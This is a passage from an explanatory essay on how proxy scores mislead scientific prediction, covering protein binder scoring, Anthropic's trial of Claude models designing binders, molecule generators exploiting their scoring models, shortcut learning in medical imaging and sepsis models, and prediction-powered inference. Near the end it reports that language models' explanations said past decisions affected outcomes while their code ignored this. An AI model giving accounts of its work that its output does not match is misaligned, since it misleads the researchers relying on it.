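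Overath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, collected 3,766 designs that laboratories had already tested against 15 targets, to find out which score best predicts binding. They predicted every structure again with several models and calculated more than 200 features for each design. They compared the features by *average precision*, which measures how close to the top a ranking places the designs that bound. For each of these designs, one calculates the share of designs ranked at or above it that bound, then averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the overall hit rate. The ipSAE from AlphaFold3 had 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE. Adding physical measures, such as how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further, but performance varied between targets.

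Confidence scores are less useful for predicting whether a designed protein will fold as intended and stay soluble. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of protein design success by AlphaFold, ESMFold, and ProteinMPNN* tested this on 614 designs from 11 studies. The models separated successes from failures only moderately well, and many failed designs had better confidence scores than successful ones.

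The choice of predictor also affects which binders a laboratory finds. Liu and colleagues used an older set of designs made with physics-based software and not filtered with AlphaFold before testing. They selected the top 1% by ipTM score from each of several predictors. Only a small fraction of the binders found this way were in the top 1% for several predictors. Most of the team works at ByteDance, which develops Protenix, one of the predictors that did well in the comparison.

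Liu and colleagues suggest that each predictor responds to different features of a protein, but noise could also explain much of the disagreement. In the previous section's worked example, two equally good scores with independent errors would share only about 13 of their top 100 designs. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that tests every design in the top 1% of at least one predictor will find more binders but must pay for more tests, while testing only the designs on which the predictors agree will miss most of the binders.

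### Anthropic's campaigns

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic tested two of its own language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, on designing protein binders for 16 targets. Using open-source design software, the models chose where on each target to bind, generated and improved candidates, and delivered ranked lists of 30 designs. They were instructed to rank the designs mainly by the combined ipSAE_min of three predictors.

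Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the designs and measured binding without knowing how the models had ranked them. One target clumped and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs tested against the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Anthropic decided whether each design counted as a binder, using a rule it wrote after both laboratories had reported. This had little effect on the total, since Adaptyv alone counted 336 binders.

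The ranking was useful. In the 41 lists from the three main campaigns, the hit rate fell steadily from the top down:

| Designs tested from each list | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 49% |
| Top 5 | 44% |
| Top 10 | 39% |
| All 30 | 28% |

After the campaigns, Anthropic rescored all the designs under uniform settings. The three predictors' combined score had an average precision of 0.52 within targets, compared with 0.31 for a random order. All the designs had already passed a filter based on the same three predictors, so the figures understate how useful the score was before selection, as Shanehsazzadeh notes.

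Seven other predictors, not used in the ranking, reached 0.57 on the same designs. Before the campaigns, Anthropic had tried its three predictors on 3,532 of the designs that Overath and colleagues collected, where their combined score reached 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold3. A Goodhart effect would produce this pattern, because selecting designs by a score makes that score less informative about the selected designs, so a score not used for selection can become the more informative one. This is only weak evidence, however, because an average of seven predictors is less noisy than an average of three, the seven were not the models in the earlier comparison, and Shanehsazzadeh gives no margin of error for the difference.

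The scores were worst at predicting which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein, bound to it. Only 3 of 90 bound BBF-14, an artificial protein, and 1 of 30 bound the enzyme 15-PGDH. The median scores for these three targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, close to the 0.72 for VEGF-A, a human growth factor that 54 of 90 designs bound. A laboratory could not have used the scores to tell these cases apart. It could not have picked out the strongest binders either, because the correlation between score and binding strength among the 354 was just 0.16.

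The campaigns are also relevant to the concern that optimising against a predictor yields designs that score well but fail when tested. One of the generators was a version of BindCraft, which directly optimises designs for AlphaFold2's confidence. Each of the seven main generators, including this one, had a hit rate between 22% and 43%. The designs had first passed a filter based on ESMFold2 and Protenix, so the BindCraft designs were not selected using AlphaFold2 alone. Shanehsazzadeh cautions that Claude chose which generator to use for each target, so these rates do not fairly compare the methods.

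*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. A language model revised designs over several rounds to raise an ipSAE score, and the team then selected 90 to test against GM2A, a protein with no previously reported designed binder. Of the 89 that the laboratory could test, nine bound. Optimising the score did not destroy its value, but about 90% of the tested designs failed. Neither team tested a comparison group of low-scoring designs, so neither trial shows how much the score contributed.

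Binding is usually a proxy as well, because a drug must do something once it binds. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition in which teams designed binders meant to make engineered immune cells multiply when they meet a protein called CD20. Only 707 of the 12,000 designs had a significant effect, and the teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* reanalysed these designs together with 603 from another competition. A low tendency to clump was a good sign in both. Several other features, such as the amount of disorder, were a good sign in one competition and a bad sign in the other, so filtering designs by these features can help one project and harm another.

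### Molecule generators that exploit their scoring model

Chemists use similar programs to design small drug molecules. A generator proposes molecules, a model trained on past measurements predicts how active each would be against a disease target, and the generator changes its proposals to raise the predicted activity.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a test of whether a generator exploits its scoring model. They split the known measurements for a target in half and trained the scoring model on one half. They also trained two control models, which the generator did not optimize against. One used the same half of the data but a different random starting point, so a molecule that scores high on the scoring model but low on this control is exploiting an accident of the scoring model's training. The other used the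 second half of the data, so a molecule that scores low on it may be exploiting a quirk of the measurements in the first half. As the generators ran, the scoring model's scores for their molecules rose well above the control models' scores.

They also showed that some benchmarks for molecule generators are easy to score well on. A trivial program that inserts a carbon atom into known molecules did very well on standard measures of whether a generator's output is valid, novel and realistic.

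In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) challenged the first finding. They argue that the problem comes from the predictive models, not the generators. If the scoring and control models already give different scores to high-scoring molecules in the original data, their scores will differ on generated molecules too, even if the generator isn't exploiting the scoring model. When they used better-behaved predictive models, the generated molecules scored well with both the scoring model and the controls.

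This changes the explanation of the problem more than the practical advice. A chemist can compare the models on held-out molecules before generating anything, and should not optimise molecules for one model's score if the control models' predictions disagree with it. But agreement between models trained on similar data is weak evidence that a molecule is active. Both papers use control models to evaluate the generated molecules, so neither shows how often those molecules would have worked in a test tube.

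A common precaution is to penalise molecules that are too unlike the training data, where the scoring model is least reliable. A chemist might, for example, give a molecule no reward unless it is similar enough to at least one measured molecule. Choosing how similar is difficult, especially when several models, each with its own training data, predict different properties. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automatically searches for limits that keep all the predictions reliable while still allowing high scores. A strict limit excludes molecules with misleading scores, but it also excludes good molecules unlike any that chemists have measured, which are often the ones a drug company wants most.

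### Error margins for designed candidates

A laboratory can instead let the search include proteins unlike those in the training data, and require reliable error margins for those predictions. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, sets the margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of the model's errors on held-out proteins. It assumes that new proteins come from the same population as the held-out ones. Designed proteins come from a different population, which depends partly on the model's own training data.

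Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction under feedback covariate shift for biomolecular design*, extend the method to this situation. They give each measured protein x a weight:

w(x) = p_design(x) / p_train(x)

The numerator is the probability that the design procedure would produce that protein, and the denominator is the probability that the source of the original data would produce it. Errors on proteins that resemble the designs therefore count for more.

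In a simplified version, where the held-out proteins play no part in training or design, the interval can become infinitely wide if the search moves too far from the old proteins. Suppose the protein laboratory has 1,000 held-out proteins whose weights add up to 1,000, and its procedure is 200 times as likely as the old source to produce a certain new design. That design has a weight of 200, or 17% of the total of 1,200. The method must allow for an arbitrarily large error on this share. Since a 90% interval can leave out only 10% of the weight, the interval for this design is infinitely wide. The laboratory's data cannot support a prediction there, so it has to measure more proteins or search closer to the old ones.

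The full method, which handles designs that depend on the training data, also requires retraining the model many times, which is impractical for a large network unless there is a shortcut. The laboratory must know the probabilities in the formula, which is feasible when it samples designs from a defined distribution but difficult when it combines several generators and picks designs by eye. The 90% coverage is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure and is not guaranteed for the single design that looks best afterwards, so the optimizer's curse can still affect that design.

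### GNoME, the A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

In materials science, researchers often select crystals by their calculated stability. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same atoms has lower energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used a Google DeepMind model called GNoME to predict the energies of a vast number of candidate crystals. They checked the promising ones with density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation, and fed the results back into training. They reported 2.2 million stable structures, about 381,000 of which remained stable when also compared with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures.

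A physics calculation made the final selection from GNoME's candidates. This protects against errors specific to the neural network, but takes much more computing per crystal. The calculation is also a proxy, because it gives the energy of a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, while chemists want a useful compound that they can make at ordinary temperatures.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries contain scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, and others are minor variations on known compounds. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of structures that other scientists had made. Those structures are good evidence that the calculations can identify real compounds, but they do not show how often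 a chemist would succeed with an untried entry, because the scientists who made them were not choosing from the list.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, seemed to provide such a test. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe giving it 58 target compounds that calculations had marked as stable or nearly so. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning models interpreted the X-ray patterns of the products. The team reported making 41 of the 58 in 17 days.

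In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the A-Lab's X-ray evidence and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable and found a systematic error in the predictions. The calculations gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as new, ordered ones.

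Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a human expert could analyse the patterns better. He maintained that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and that the laboratory had made the compounds it set out to make. Both sides agree that the robots can carry out syntheses, but they disagree about how many products were the predicted compounds and how many of those were new. Until independent specialists settle that, the figure of 41 is not a reliable count of discoveries.

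Neither the stability score nor the X-ray software accounted for disorder in the crystals. The candidates chosen by calculation were ordered crystals, and the software compared the X-ray patterns with those expected structures, so a disordered product could pass as a success at both stages. An expert can catch the mistake by analysing each pattern by hand, but this loses much of the speed that automation is meant to provide.

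## Accurate for the wrong reason: shortcuts, wrong targets and leaked decisions

A model can pass a held-out test and then fail in use even when nobody selects cases by their scores. The protein laboratory might get a bad prediction for one design that a colleague happened to make. Four faults can cause such failures.

- A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training and test data, but not for the reason that matters, such as membership of the protein family that supplied most of the old binders.
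- A *wrong label* is a recorded answer that differs from the target. The laboratory may have recorded proteins that stick to everything as binders.
- A *leaked decision* is an input that already contains an expert's judgement. If biochemists made a second batch only of proteins they thought promising, the number of batches will predict binding in the old data, but it will be zero for every new design.
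- *Underspecification* means that the training and test data fit several models equally well, although those models will behave differently on new cases.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where outside researchers have retested models on large hospital records. The protein examples are invented to illustrate the same faults in research.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

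Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

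The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two together, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also managed only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. In the mixed test set, about 92% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from the NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. It orders a random positive and negative correctly in about 73% of pairs, and in another 25% both come from the same hospital, so the rule can only toss a coin:

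AUC ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which uses no information about anyone's lungs.

A neural network that the team trained to tell the two hospitals apart was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. A metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right was a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network made no errors in distinguishing X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those from its inpatient wards. The department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, so a model built for a single hospital can learn a shortcut too. The team noticed the difference between the scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

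The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not prove that the model was worse at reading lungs in Indiana, since 0.815 is slightly above its score within either training hospital. It lost the advantage it had gained from telling the hospitals apart. A further experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

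| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All four unequal groups produced a worse model for Indiana than the equal group did, although the differences in the last column are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. A developer who picked the model with the best held-out score would have picked the worst one for Indiana.

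Early models for detecting COVID-19 were even more exposed to this problem, because their developers often took the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this worst-case confounding, because a model can learn to tell the datasets apart without detecting the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether this had happened. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model typical of dozens of published ones, made hundreds of slight variations of it, and saw performance drop on new datasets.

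Developers who know the shortcut can train against it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It predicted better at outside hospitals than a standard model. To use this method, developers must identify the misleading feature in advance, which Zech and colleagues could not have done for the scanners.

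### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

US health systems use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs so that they can offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined one such program, which predicted what a patient's care would cost instead of how ill the patient was. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Yet Zhang and Coston (2026) point out in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that the score appeared accurate for both groups as a prediction of cost. The two groups had unequal access to care, so the same illness led to different spending.

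Suppose patients in two groups each need $10,000 of care, but those in one group have poorer access and receive only $7,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will score that group 30% lower. A patient in that group would need about $14,300 of care to get the same score as a patient in the other group who needs $10,000. More training data would only make the model better at predicting the unequal spending.

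The researchers found the fault by comparing the program's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which the program was not designed to predict. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A label can also record the outcome correctly, but under conditions that the model's use would change. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that a neural network was the most accurate, but that a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of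 them died. A hospital that used this rule to send such patients home would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

Zhang and Coston formalize this problem, which they call *decision dependency*. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient, T whether the patient received an intervention (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome the patient would have had without the intervention. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for patients with the same X, but a hospital deciding whom to treat needs E[Y(0) | X].

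Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the recorded death rate is 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others. Asthma then appears to halve the risk of death, although it would double the risk if everyone received ordinary care.

The usual remedy is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention:

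E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This works under two conditions. Among patients with the same X, the choice of whom to treat must be unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. Every type of patient must also sometimes go untreated. The asthma example breaks the second condition. The records include no untreated asthma patients, so no analysis of those records alone can recover the 20%.

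Research data can have wrong labels too. If the A-Lab's critics are right, a model trained on its reported successes would get credit for repeating the X-ray software's mistakes, just as a model could get credit in the ATLAS test for repeating a prototype's mistakes.

### Inputs that contain the expert's decision

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors must treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is proprietary, but it is a form of logistic regression, a simple technique. Its inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection.

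The label used for Epic's sepsis model had a related fault. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh and his colleagues found 0.63 when they used a definition closer to the federal one on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations. Singh thinks Epic's definition of sepsis is not one that matters to patients, though he does not call its analysis wrong.

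Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came after doctors had begun to act. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and noted when doctors first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then counted only the predictions made up to a certain point:

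| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did little better than chance before doctors acted, when a warning would be most useful. Counting only predictions made before the order for a blood culture lowered its AUC to 0.53, and counting only those made before the order for fluids lowered it to 0.61. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

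The leaked decisions probably do not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is harder because the record contains less. Patients typically had 22 clinical orders by the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 is due to predicting earlier, the same effect accounts for more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15. The scoring method may also have lowered both models' AUCs. It used each patient's highest score, and a patient who never develops sepsis can have days of scores to take the maximum from, while a sepsis patient may have only a few hours.

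An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that organisations with other workflows had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes. Results vary by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions.

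In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed the earlier criticisms and can be adjusted to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. A useful model was therefore possible, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

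The new results still depend partly on doctors' decisions. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the study leaves out septic patients whom nobody treated. The hospitals were already using the model, and its alerts may have prompted some of the orders. Patients also meet the formal definition of sepsis late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that warns doctors five hours before that point would therefore alert them two hours after the clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics.

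### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from cases where a flawed feature improves the test score. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so a model needed the ink to get the best test score, and retraining would produce another model that relied on it. In an underspecified problem, a sound model could score as well as a flawed one, and arbitrary details of training determine which the developer gets.

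Suppose some of the laboratory's old proteins have a well-shaped pocket, which makes them bind, and a certain surface loop, which does nothing. Every old protein has either both or neither. A model that relies on the pocket and a model that relies on the loop will make the same predictions for all 5,000 old proteins, and both may be 90% accurate. If a new design program adds the loop to half of its designs at random, the pocket model will still be right 90% of the time, but the loop model will be right only 50% of the time. The random numbers that training starts from may determine which model the laboratory gets.

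The laboratory can look for this problem without bench work by training the model ten times from different random starting points and comparing the predictions for the new designs. If the predictions disagree, some of the models must be wrong, even though all ten passed the same test. Agreement is less informative, because all ten may rely on the loop.

D'Amour and colleagues used a similar procedure on production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In each field, models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on *stress tests*, which probe a particular property of a model. A stratified test compares accuracy between groups, such as protein families. A shifted test uses data that differ in a known way, such as data from another instrument. A contrastive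 test changes one detail of an input, for example by deleting the loop, and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't. D'Amour and colleagues also found that steering a model towards sound features need not lower its held-out accuracy, so the laboratory may be able to fix the fault and keep its test score.

### The same faults in newer models

Many scientists now build their models by adapting a *foundation model*, which a developer has already trained on a very large dataset, often without labels. Training without labels avoids wrong labels at that stage, but the data can still contain shortcuts. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) found that shortcuts are widespread in popular image models trained this way. In medical and industrial examples, models built on top of them lost accuracy when the data changed in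 plausible ways. A shortcut in a foundation model can therefore affect the work of researchers who did not train it.

Researchers also ask language models to build predictive models, so the language model can influence what is predicted. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for decision dependency in the code they wrote for child-welfare, healthcare and employment tasks. Without a hint in the request, none of the six models tested in August 2026 did so in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of the child-welfare responses and 2% of the healthcare ones. In employment, the older models did so in 20% of responses and the newer ones in 78%.

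In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses and 40% of their healthcare responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. A researcher who reads only the explanation would think the analysis was sound.

These failures depend partly on what the user asks for. Some responses openly stated that they predicted outcomes under past practice, which is legitimate if the user wants that. When the request described the intervention and the intended use, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code, and full instructions brought the rate of suitable code to 99% or more across all the models. A researcher who has noticed the problem can therefore get help with it, but one who has not would send the bare request, which usually leads to the wrong model.

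### Would broader test data be enough?

Broader testing can catch some shortcuts but may miss others. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on X-rays from a variety of outside hospitals, which would have exposed a model that relied on identifying whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai or the NIH. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may keep working at new hospitals, so a good result there does not show that the model has learned to recognize the disease. They conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI, though whether explanations reliably expose such faults is a separate question.

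Chest drains are a shortcut that works almost everywhere. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, and they show up on X-rays. Suppose 80% of the collapsed-lung patients in a test set already have a drain, and a model detects only drains. It will find 80% of the cases, and adding ten hospitals that treat patients the same way won't change that figure. But it will miss every untreated patient, and these are the patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing the model separately on patients without drains would reveal this, even with data from a single hospital.

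Wrong labels and leaked decisions can survive broader testing in the same way. Spending depends on access to care at many hospitals, and doctors everywhere order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. Each fault calls for its own check:

| Fault | Most useful check | When the check can miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Test on cases where the suspect feature and the answer come apart | Nobody has thought of the feature |
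| Wrong label | Compare the label with a more direct measurement on a sample of cases | The direct measurement depends on the same past decisions |
| Leaked decision | Count only predictions made before the expert first acted | The expert's suspicion affected earlier records too |
| Underspecification | Retrain several times and compare the models on stress tests | All the models share the fault, or no stress test covers it |

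Broader data support the assumption that new cases will resemble the tested ones, but not the assumption that the label is what researchers want to predict. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to defend both.

The reply is correct if the test cases match those the model will face in use, the model gets only the inputs it would have then, and the test measures the target directly. Hospitals can rarely run such a test, because they cannot leave sick patients untreated to see what happens. The protein laboratory can run one by synthesizing a random sample of its new designs, measuring their binding at the bench and comparing the results with the scores. If the scores predict binding well, the laboratory can use them for further designs from the same program without knowing why they work, but it still cannot claim to know what makes the proteins bind.

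## Predictions used as if they were measurements

After its tests, the protein laboratory has measurements for 100 designs and only scores for the other 9,900. Suppose it wants to know what share of all its designs bind, or whether designs with more electric charge bind better. The quickest method, called a *naive analysis*, is to fill in the missing measurements with scores and run the usual statistics. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty examples of research where later analyses can use predicted values, including causes of death that language models infer from caregivers' accounts and economic activity that neural networks estimate from satellite images.

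### A different target and too much certainty

A researcher wants to estimate a quantity θ, such as the slope of a line, that depends on the relationship between a measured outcome Y and the characteristics under study, X. The naive analysis uses the predicted outcome Ŷ in place of Y, so it estimates η instead. Collecting more predictions brings the estimate closer to η, but η generally differs from θ, and that difference is the *bias* of the naive analysis.

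The naive analysis also leaves out two sources of variance. Real outcomes scatter around any prediction, and the model is itself uncertain because it learned from a limited number of cases. Leaving these out usually makes the error margins too narrow.

Salerno and colleagues show both faults in a simulation. They generated ten independent inputs, Z₁ to Z₁₀, and an outcome equal to their sum plus random noise, with every input and the noise having a variance of 1. The researcher wants the slope of the outcome on Z₁, which is 1. Salerno and colleagues trained four models on 1,000 cases, each with a different set of inputs, then predicted the outcome for 1,000 new cases and calculated the slope from the predictions. Their formulas give these results for an ideal model:

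| Inputs the model received | Variation in the outcome it can explain | Naive slope | Naive 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 91% | 1 | ±0.19 |
| Z₁ and Z₂ | 18% | 1 | ±0.06 |
| Z₂ to Z₁₀ | 82% | 0 | ±0.19 |
| Z₂ and Z₃ | 18% | 0 | ±0.09 |

With measured outcomes, the slope would be 1, with a margin of ±0.20. The simulation used random forests, which average many decision trees and tend to shrink the slope slightly towards zero even when Z₁ is one of their inputs.

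The third model is the most misleading. Its predictions correlate at about 0.9 with the true outcomes, but they contain no information about Z₁, so the slope is near zero and the margin excludes the right answer. If the protein laboratory's model never received a design's charge, a naive analysis could likewise find that charge has no effect on binding. When the missing input is correlated with inputs the model did receive, the estimated effect can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

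The second model gives the right slope, but the naive margin of ±0.06 is too narrow. The model learned the effect of Z₁ from 1,000 noisy cases, so its slope is about as uncertain as one calculated from measured data. Salerno and colleagues write that accuracy can be high in all four cases, but this is hard to reconcile with their set-up, since a model with two of the ten inputs can explain only 18% of the variation. The third model is enough to support their point.

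### Accuracy for individuals and errors for groups

Researchers who study turnout in US elections often have to guess each voter's race, because many voter files do not record it. Florida's files record it, so Salerno and colleagues could compare guesses with the race voters reported. They assigned each voter to the most probable race for their surname, then estimated what share of each group voted in 2008.

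For voters in the "Other" category, the guesses were 96% accurate, but the naive turnout estimate was 62.1%, 1.7 percentage points below the true figure of 63.8%. The group is probably small, so the accuracy figure means little, as with the rare events among the ATLAS alerts. The AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. For Black voters, the guesses were only 88% accurate, but the turnout estimate was off by just 0.1 points.

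Using predictions as measurements can cause errors even when the formula behind them is simple and well understood. Health researchers, for example, use body mass index as a proxy for body fat. Salerno and colleagues compared it with X-ray scans that measure fat directly, using data from a US national health survey. The two measures were strongly correlated, but when the researchers used each one to define obesity and related obesity to age, sex and race, some of the associations differed in size or even direction. Researchers can detect this kind of error by running the same analysis on predicted and measured values for people who have both.

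### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of measured cases to correct an analysis of a much larger set of predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for averages, medians, regression slopes and many other quantities. For an average, the method has three steps:

1. Average the model's predictions over the N cases that nobody has measured.
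2. Run the model on n measured cases, and average its errors (prediction minus measurement).
3. Subtract the average error from the average prediction.

In symbols, with f for the model, X̃ᵢ for an unmeasured case, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ for a measured case and its result:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Both averages are uncertain, so the 95% margin combines them:

±1.96 √(σ²_error/n + σ²_prediction/N)

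Here σ²_error is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_prediction is the variance of its predictions. Because N is large, the margin depends mostly on the variance of the errors and the number of measured cases.

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a body of papers report a positive result. A model labels 30% of 10,000 papers positive. The team also reads another 500 papers, drawn at random from the same source. The model again labels 30% of these positive, but the team finds that only 24% are. The model wrongly labelled 41 papers positive (8.2%) and missed 11 positive ones (2.2%), so it overestimates the share by 8.2 − 2.2 = 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

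| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Naive analysis of 10,000 predictions | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 24% | ±2.9 points |
| The 500 hand labels alone | 24% | ±3.7 points |

The naive estimate has the narrowest margin but is the only wrong one, even though the model labelled almost 90% of the papers correctly. A million predictions would shrink its margin to ±0.09 points around the same wrong figure. The corrected estimate is right and takes less work than hand labels alone. Without the model, the team would have to read about 820 papers to reach the same margin of ±2.9 points. Adding more unread papers would hardly narrow that margin, which would still be ±2.8 points with a million.

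The correction stays valid however bad the predictions are. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) puts the cost of poor predictions as a mere failure to improve precision, but with the formula above it can be higher. If the model labelled papers by tossing a coin, the corrected margin would be ±5.8 points, worse than ignoring the model. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, fixes this with a weight, λ, that the method chooses from the data:

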